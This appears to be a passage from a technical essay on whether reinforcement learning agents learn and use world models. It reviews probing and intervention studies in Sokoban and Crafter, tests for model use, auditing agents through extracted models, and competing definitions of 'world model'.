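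Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside this network. They trained linear probes to make predictions about every square of the board. One probe predicted in which of four directions the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. The probes predicted much better from the network's activity than from the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which allowed fifteen more passes through the layers, the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate.

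They then tested whether the plans affect what the agent does. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first squares of the long route read as part of the plan. The agent tended to take the long route, and random alterations had much less effect. This is evidence that the agent uses the plans, which a procedure that examines only the policy can't provide. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* cites the study as evidence that model-free agents develop implicit forward models, but notes that the study doesn't examine whether such a model is unique or how to extract it.

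Finding a plan in a network does not show that the network uses a transition model, however, because it could in principle recognise a good plan from the layout of the board without working through the effects of each push. Later studies of similar networks come closer to settling this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan that predicts the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead and influences them. It also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the mechanism to individual weights. Some of these weights encode how each action changes a position, and the network applies them repeatedly to extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from their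 targets. When the plan meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to form.

Here the network does compute with a description of transitions, but that description is a rule for moving one square, applied all over the board, rather than a table of probabilities for whole board positions. An outside procedure might recover a correct table of that kind from the agent's choices, but the table would not resemble what the network uses. The finding also doesn't carry over easily to other agents. This network applies the same weights to every square and makes several passes per move, which suits planning on a grid, and Sokoban rewards planning more than many tasks do. The Reacher agent's network, by contrast, makes a single pass through its layers.

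Richens and colleagues have a more general doubt about experiments that alter a network's activity. Researchers often take a sensible response to the change as proof that the network has a world model, but responding sensibly to interventions may already require a causal model, so the argument risks being circular. This is a fair objection to assuming that the agent will respond consistently. It is weaker against the Sokoban experiments because they could have failed. The altered plan might not have affected the route, or random changes might have worked just as well.

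### Values that follow the rules of Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) make a weaker inference. They used PPO, a common model-free method, to train an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. PPO trains a policy, which chooses the actions, and a value function, which helps to improve the policy. The researchers changed only one feature of a game state at a time and checked whether the value function's predictions were ordered as the rules of the game would suggest.

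An agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. For 3,483 states just before the agent first collected a diamond, the researchers created versions with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases. They ran similar tests for other rules:

| Test | Share of states in the expected order |
|---|---|
| Iron is worth most together with a stone pickaxe | 87.67% |
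| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Water is worth most to a thirsty agent in poor health | 82.25% |
| Food is worth most to a hungry agent in poor health | 83.24% |

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. Their results rule out a network that simply adds a bonus whenever a diamond is in view. But an accurate value function has to depend on the combination of diamond and pickaxe whether or not it predicts what comes next. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the states came from the moment just before a reward, and the agent had already learned from many episodes that such combinations lead to reward. A large enough table of values would pass the same tests. The researchers didn't test whether the network could predict the next state, or whether the policy uses anything the value function has learned. All the results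 come from one training run.

The same study found that values fell as the agent's inventory grew, probably because a full inventory usually means that few rewards are left. When the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late state from the same episode, both states had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one in 89.1% of episodes. As a result, a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe typically has a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe, even though the pickaxe is needed to mine the stone. The value function has learned good predictors of reward, but they only sometimes match the rules.

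### What would show that an agent uses a model

The most direct test is to find the part of an agent that appears to represent a transition, change only that part, and check whether the agent then chooses as it would if it were planning with the altered model. In the first maze, suppose a researcher edits a model-based agent so that the west room leads to the blue box and the east room to the red one. The agent will then go east to reach the red box and west to reach the blue one, although it has never practised in a maze with that layout. The single edit changes its behaviour for both goals in ways the researcher can predict.

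A Q-learner with a table for each goal has no entry that does this, so the researcher would have to alter the Q-values for each goal separately. Changing one row of an SR isn't enough either, since the agent in the six-state example still preferred state 1 after it had corrected its rows for states 3 and 4.

The test has to allow for when an agent uses its model. A Dyna agent looks up a Q-value when it acts, so editing its model doesn't change its choices until it has replayed enough imagined steps. If a researcher tests only the next action, the agent will look as if it doesn't use its model.

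In a neural network, it is hard to find what to edit. A probe can read information that the network never uses, so a successful probe is only a first step. The edit should affect several goals that depend on the same transition and leave other goals alone, and random edits of the same size should not have this selective effect. Most of the Sokoban experiments altered the plan instead of the transitions behind it. A stricter test would change the weights that encode a push and then predict the faulty plans that follow. Researchers could also check whether extra computing time improves choices in unfamiliar situations, but this is weaker evidence because any iterative process might benefit from more time.

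Many studies of world models alter a network's encoding of the current state, such as where the pieces are on a board. If the network then makes moves that suit the altered position, it uses that encoding. A model-free agent should respond in the same way, since it also chooses actions based on its current state.

### Auditing an agent through an extracted model

Richens and colleagues hope that extraction will help people check the safety of capable agents. Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the agent's environment, which the agent may learn to know better than its supervisors do. They prove that such a model can be recovered if the agent is competent enough, and that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long goals. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights.

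For some purposes, it makes no difference whether the agent uses the model. An auditor can run the agent's policy inside the recovered model to check, for example, whether it ever enters a forbidden area. The forecast is reliable if the model is accurate for the transitions that matter, but it can miss rare accidents. Even if the agent achieves goals of up to 100 steps as well as possible, the theorem allows an error of about 0.0045 for an outcome with a probability of 0.001, so the auditor could get an estimate of zero for the accident they are looking for.

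Other uses do depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Before the swap in the six-state example, an auditor could recover a perfect model from the SR agent. If the auditor assumed that the agent plans with this model, they would expect it to switch to state 2 after seeing the new transitions from states 3 and 4, but it stays with state 1. The same mistake could affect judgements about intent. Some of the proposals that Richens and colleagues cite define intent or deception using a model of what the agent's actions lead to. A recovered model may show that an action often causes harm, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the harm when it chose the action.

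The need to name states and goals in advance is a bigger obstacle in the cases that motivate this work, where an agent understands a domain that its supervisors can't model. The supervisors may not know which states to ask about, and a procedure built on their list won't reveal the ones they left out. They also have to test the agent's competence on goals in the real environment, because an agent that performs poorly on those goals can give a misleading model. Richens and colleagues add that extraction may miss a model that the agent does have, for instance because the agent plans badly, and that probes might find it.

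An auditor can use an agent's predicted values to help find and correct a fault in its rewards, without recovering any transitions or knowing whether the agent has a world model. In Crafter, 69% of the agent's episodes ended with it walking into lava. Death by lava carried no penalty, while losing health did, and the value function gave a negative value to 72% of the states just before these deaths. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared, and the new agent did much better at the two hardest tasks.

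An audit of what an agent can do can underestimate what others could do with the information inside it. Tests of the Reacher agent would show only that it can move to four positions, but anyone with its Q-values and reward functions could extract a model and use it to train a policy that controls the arm's speed.

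## Which of these count as world models

Whether these agents have world models depends on how they work and on what the term requires. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) did much to popularise the term. They trained a large neural network to compress what an agent sees and predict what comes next, then trained a small controller to choose actions from the network's output. Researchers have since used the term so widely that the survey *World Models* (2026) finds no generally accepted definition. Some of the systems it covers generate realistic video without representing actions at all. By contrast, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to handle data from every perceptual modality, which would exclude even a perfect transition model of the five-state maze.

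### What the name might require

Richens and colleagues require a world model to approximate the probability of each next state after any action, because an agent can use these predictions to plan for any goal.

A model that predicts one step well may still go wrong over many steps. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes predictors from simulators. A simulator's predictions must stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the rules of the environment. A model can meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, a model of the maze in which every action leads towards the red box might stay coherent, but it would be useless for comparing actions. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) includes simulation in its definition because simulation lets a machine compare possible futures before acting.

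A third requirement is that the model should support good decisions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* allows "world model" to mean any system that predicts or generates future states. But for a system intended for decision-making, it requires evidence that the system correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions and how good those results would be. It ranks such evidence on eight levels, from realistic images to improvements in a policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a shorter scale of plausible, controllable and actionable models, and only actionable models have to be useful for decisions.

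Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests a weaker requirement, that an agent should contain the information in a transition model in some form. They describe learning a sufficiently capable policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning such a model. This requirement can easily become too weak. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970) supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, so a controller that always takes the same action could count as a model.

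The last requirement is that the agent use the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a large enough lookup table could predict every next position in noughts and crosses, but see no point in calling it a model of the game. They look inside the network because accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't show how well it will generalise. They look for a simple function, such as a linear one, that reads some aspect of the world from the network's activity. They call the encoding "learned" if no equally simple function can read the same thing from the raw input, and "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output. However, their definition covers only the present state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work, so the Q-learner with a camera described earlier could meet it.

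Not everyone thinks a model must be used to count as a world model. Chu and colleagues would count a weather emulator as one even if nobody plans with it. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that takes no actions itself but uses a world model to assess the actions other AI systems propose.

### Explicit and implicit models

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a world model explicit if the agent can query a learned transition function to simulate the future. In an implicit world model, predictive information shapes the agent's representations or policy, but the agent has no separate function to query. MuZero and a full transition model are explicit by this definition, while Q-values for many goals are at most implicit. The successor representation is harder to classify because the agent can look up its long-run predictions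 but can't use them to simulate one step at a time.

Oh's main argument for explicit models is that an agent can learn how the world works once and reuse that knowledge for any goal. This argument doesn't apply equally to all the models Oh calls explicit. For example, MuZero trains its dynamics network on one task, and this training doesn't ensure that the network's predictions are correct for a different reward.

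Other papers use "implicit" differently. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots that map inputs directly to actions. *WMLLM* (2026) applies it to a policy that predicts the relevant outcomes before acting but has no separate module for prediction. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "implicit" whether an agent makes any predictions when it chooses an action.

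### The case for requiring state predictions

Anyone who can observe the states can check a model that predicts them. Suppose a model of the original maze gives the hall its correct value of 7.29 because two errors cancel out. It predicts that the door to the west room always works and that the red box holds 9 instead of 10. Checking the hall's value would reveal neither error, even over thousands of episodes, but checking the predicted states would reveal the first error as soon as "west" led to the east room.

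State predictions are also reusable when the rewards change. This matters most when nobody knows in advance what the agent will have to do.

Checking states also helps where it is impossible to try out decisions. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) uses medicine as its test case because doctors can't learn by trial and error when mistakes are irreversible. The paper concludes that a model's value lies in supporting counterfactual reasoning and planning, not in how realistic its predictions look. But a doctor can't give the same patient two treatments and compare the results, so one of the few checks left is to compare the predicted effects of the chosen treatment with what happens to the patient. This doesn't show whether the model is right about the alternative.

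### The case for judging a model by its decisions

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* replies that a completely accurate model is sufficient but not necessary for planning, and that an agent with limited capacity can't learn one. In the earlier example of the room with flickering lights, predicting the lights would make the model far larger without improving the agent's choices.

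Even with the strict definition, we have to decide which errors matter. Richens and colleagues allow some error in the probability of each next state. Suppose there are 10,000 states, and an action leads to one of 100 of them with probability 0.01 each. A model that spreads the probability evenly over all 10,000 is off by at most 0.0099 for any state, yet it gives a 99% chance of reaching states the action never leads to. A smaller error limit would exclude this model, but how small it needs to be depends on the environment and on what the predictions are for.

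Grimm and colleagues therefore compare models only on the policies and functions that the agent will use. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* similarly recommends that researchers state which policies, values and outcomes a model has to get right. This standard can be demanding because planners tend to find the places where a model is too optimistic, so a model with a low average error can still lead to a disastrous choice.

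The decision-centred view is more convincing when the designers can list the agent's tasks. If they can't, they don't know which errors are harmless, and the case for predicting states becomes much stronger.

### The six kinds of model compared

The table applies to an agent that knows the new rewards, or has seen the changed transitions where they occur, but hasn't practised the whole route again and doesn't use replay.

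| | Predicts states | Handles new rewards | Handles new policies | Handles changed transitions | Used in choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | Long-run visits only | Yes, under its old policy | No | No | Yes |
| Value-equivalent model | Not necessarily | Only if training covered them | Only if training covered them | Not reliably | Yes |
| Partial model | Some features or actions | If its features determine them | If its features and actions cover them | If its features and actions cover them | Yes |
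| MuZero's latent model | Latent states only | Needs more training | Less accurately | Needs more training | Yes |
| Q-values for many goals | No | Only for goals it has learned | No | No | Q-values yes, recoverable model unknown |
| Full transition model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent plans with it |

An agent with a successor representation only looks up how often it expects to visit each state in the long run, even if an outsider could recover more from those numbers. The expected visits depend on the agent's old policy, which may no longer be a good one if the rewards change.

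Suppose an agent has a model of the original maze that is value-equivalent only for the best policy's value function. The model could predict that "west" leads straight to the red box with probability 0.62 and to the blue box with probability 0.38, because this gives the true average value of the next state, 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 5 = 8.1. It could also predict that "east" leads to the blue box with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode. The Q-values in the hall would still be 7.29 for "west" and 4.05 for "east".

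If the agent also gets a reward of 10 for leaving the east room, going east is worth 13.05 and going west 9.09. The agent still goes west because its predicted paths from the hall skip both rooms. It makes the same mistake if the passages swap and it corrects its predictions only for the two rooms. An agent that had kept its old experience could refit the model to the new values, but this would be a form of replay.

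The entries for partial models describe a model that predicts its own future inputs, so the agent can plan with it. A set of general value functions behaves more like the successor representation.

**MuZero's latent model.** MuZero's latent states don't have to match real ones, so the strict definition excludes its model even though Oh calls it explicit. The entry for new policies is based on He and colleagues' tests. For new rewards, *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test similar to revaluation experiments in psychology. The agent first learns that one end of an environment gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. The first reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only near that end, where a one-way passage keeps it from leaving. The test measures how much more training the agent needs before it reliably heads for the other end from the middle.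 An ideal model-based agent needs none. In a version of the Mountain Car task, MuZero adapted faster than a model-free agent but fell short of this ideal. The test didn't change any transitions, so MuZero's entry for new transitions is inferred from how it trains.

**Q-values for many goals.** A network may generalise to goals similar to those it has learned, but the Reacher agent couldn't take a goal about speed as input. The last entry separates the Q-values, which the agent compares to choose actions, from any model an outsider could extract from them.

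For the full transition model, the last entry allows for cases like Dyna and the weather emulator. The entry for changed transitions also has a limit. Suppose the lamp in the hall always comes on exactly when the west door works. The transition probabilities don't show whether the lamp controls the door, the door controls the lamp, or something else controls both. If someone breaks the lamp, the agent has to see what happens to the door before it can plan correctly. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

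### Where the dispute is only about words

Two researchers who agree about everything in the SR's row would expect the same choices from the agent in the six-state example. If only one of them calls M a world model, their disagreement is purely verbal.

Grimm and colleagues argue that agents often don't need a full transition model, while Richens and colleagues argue that general agents can't avoid learning one. This apparent conflict is only partly a matter of wording. The first claim is about what designers should train a model to predict for a limited set of uses, while the second is about what an agent's policy must contain if the agent can achieve many different goals. Both can be true, since requiring value equivalence for enough functions and policies also leads to the true transition model.

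The remaining question is a factual one about how varied and long-term an agent's goals are. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it has to achieve in its next step even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. In the maze, for example, an agent that has to be in the west room one step from now should choose "west" whether the door works 80% of the time or 10%. It needs to know the door's reliability only for goals where that affects the best choice, such as those in the extraction procedure.

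Most agents probably fall between these extremes. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals. Their procedure still recovered transition models with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. This suggests that the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on perfect competence, though we can't infer from such a small environment how much a robot or a game-playing program would have to learn.

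The verbal question becomes important when someone uses the name to predict what an agent will do. Different meanings support different predictions:

| If "world model" means that | One can expect that |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts next states | Its forecasts will hold for unfamiliar sequences of actions, within the model's error |
| Its model supports certain decisions | It will choose well in the tasks and policies covered |
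| An outsider can recover a model | Someone could train another agent in the recovered model |
| The agent plans with a model | Changing one transition in the model will change its plans for every goal that depends on it |

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* finds that researchers often claim more about a model than their evidence supports. An auditor who expects an SR agent to plan with the model recovered from it makes the same mistake.

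### Evidence that would change a classification

A value-equivalent model would belong with full transition models if it also gave the right averages for functions unrelated to its training. In the earlier example with 10 states, nine suitable functions would be enough to check this. A large environment would need far more, but testing the model on a sample of new functions could still show how far its accuracy extends beyond its original task.

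Researchers could test MuZero's model by freezing the representation and dynamics networks and retraining only the reward, value and policy networks for a new reward. If the agent then planned well for many unrelated rewards, its latent states would have to contain much more about the environment than its original task required. A decoder trained without changing the latent states could add to this evidence by predicting real observations after unfamiliar actions. If it could predict only some features, MuZero's model would count as a partial model.

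If an agent classified as using an SR passed both the transition test and the policy test with no opportunity for replay, it would probably be planning with a transition model. For an agent with Q-values for many goals, the best evidence of planning would come from editing a single transition, as described earlier.

Failing a behavioural test is weaker evidence that a model is missing. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested simple agents on a grid, with a score that counts the extra training steps, weighted by how often the agent still fails:

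| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Transition model with full planning | 0 |
| Transition model, updating one state's value per step | 1,720 |
| The same, with an irrelevant variable that multiplies the states by 10 | 15,670 |
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 39,520 |

The agent in the third row had a transition model but did slightly worse than Sarsa(λ), which had none. It did worse because it planned too little to spread the new information through its values. Giving such an agent more time to plan, without new experience, would help show whether it lacks a model or uses one poorly.
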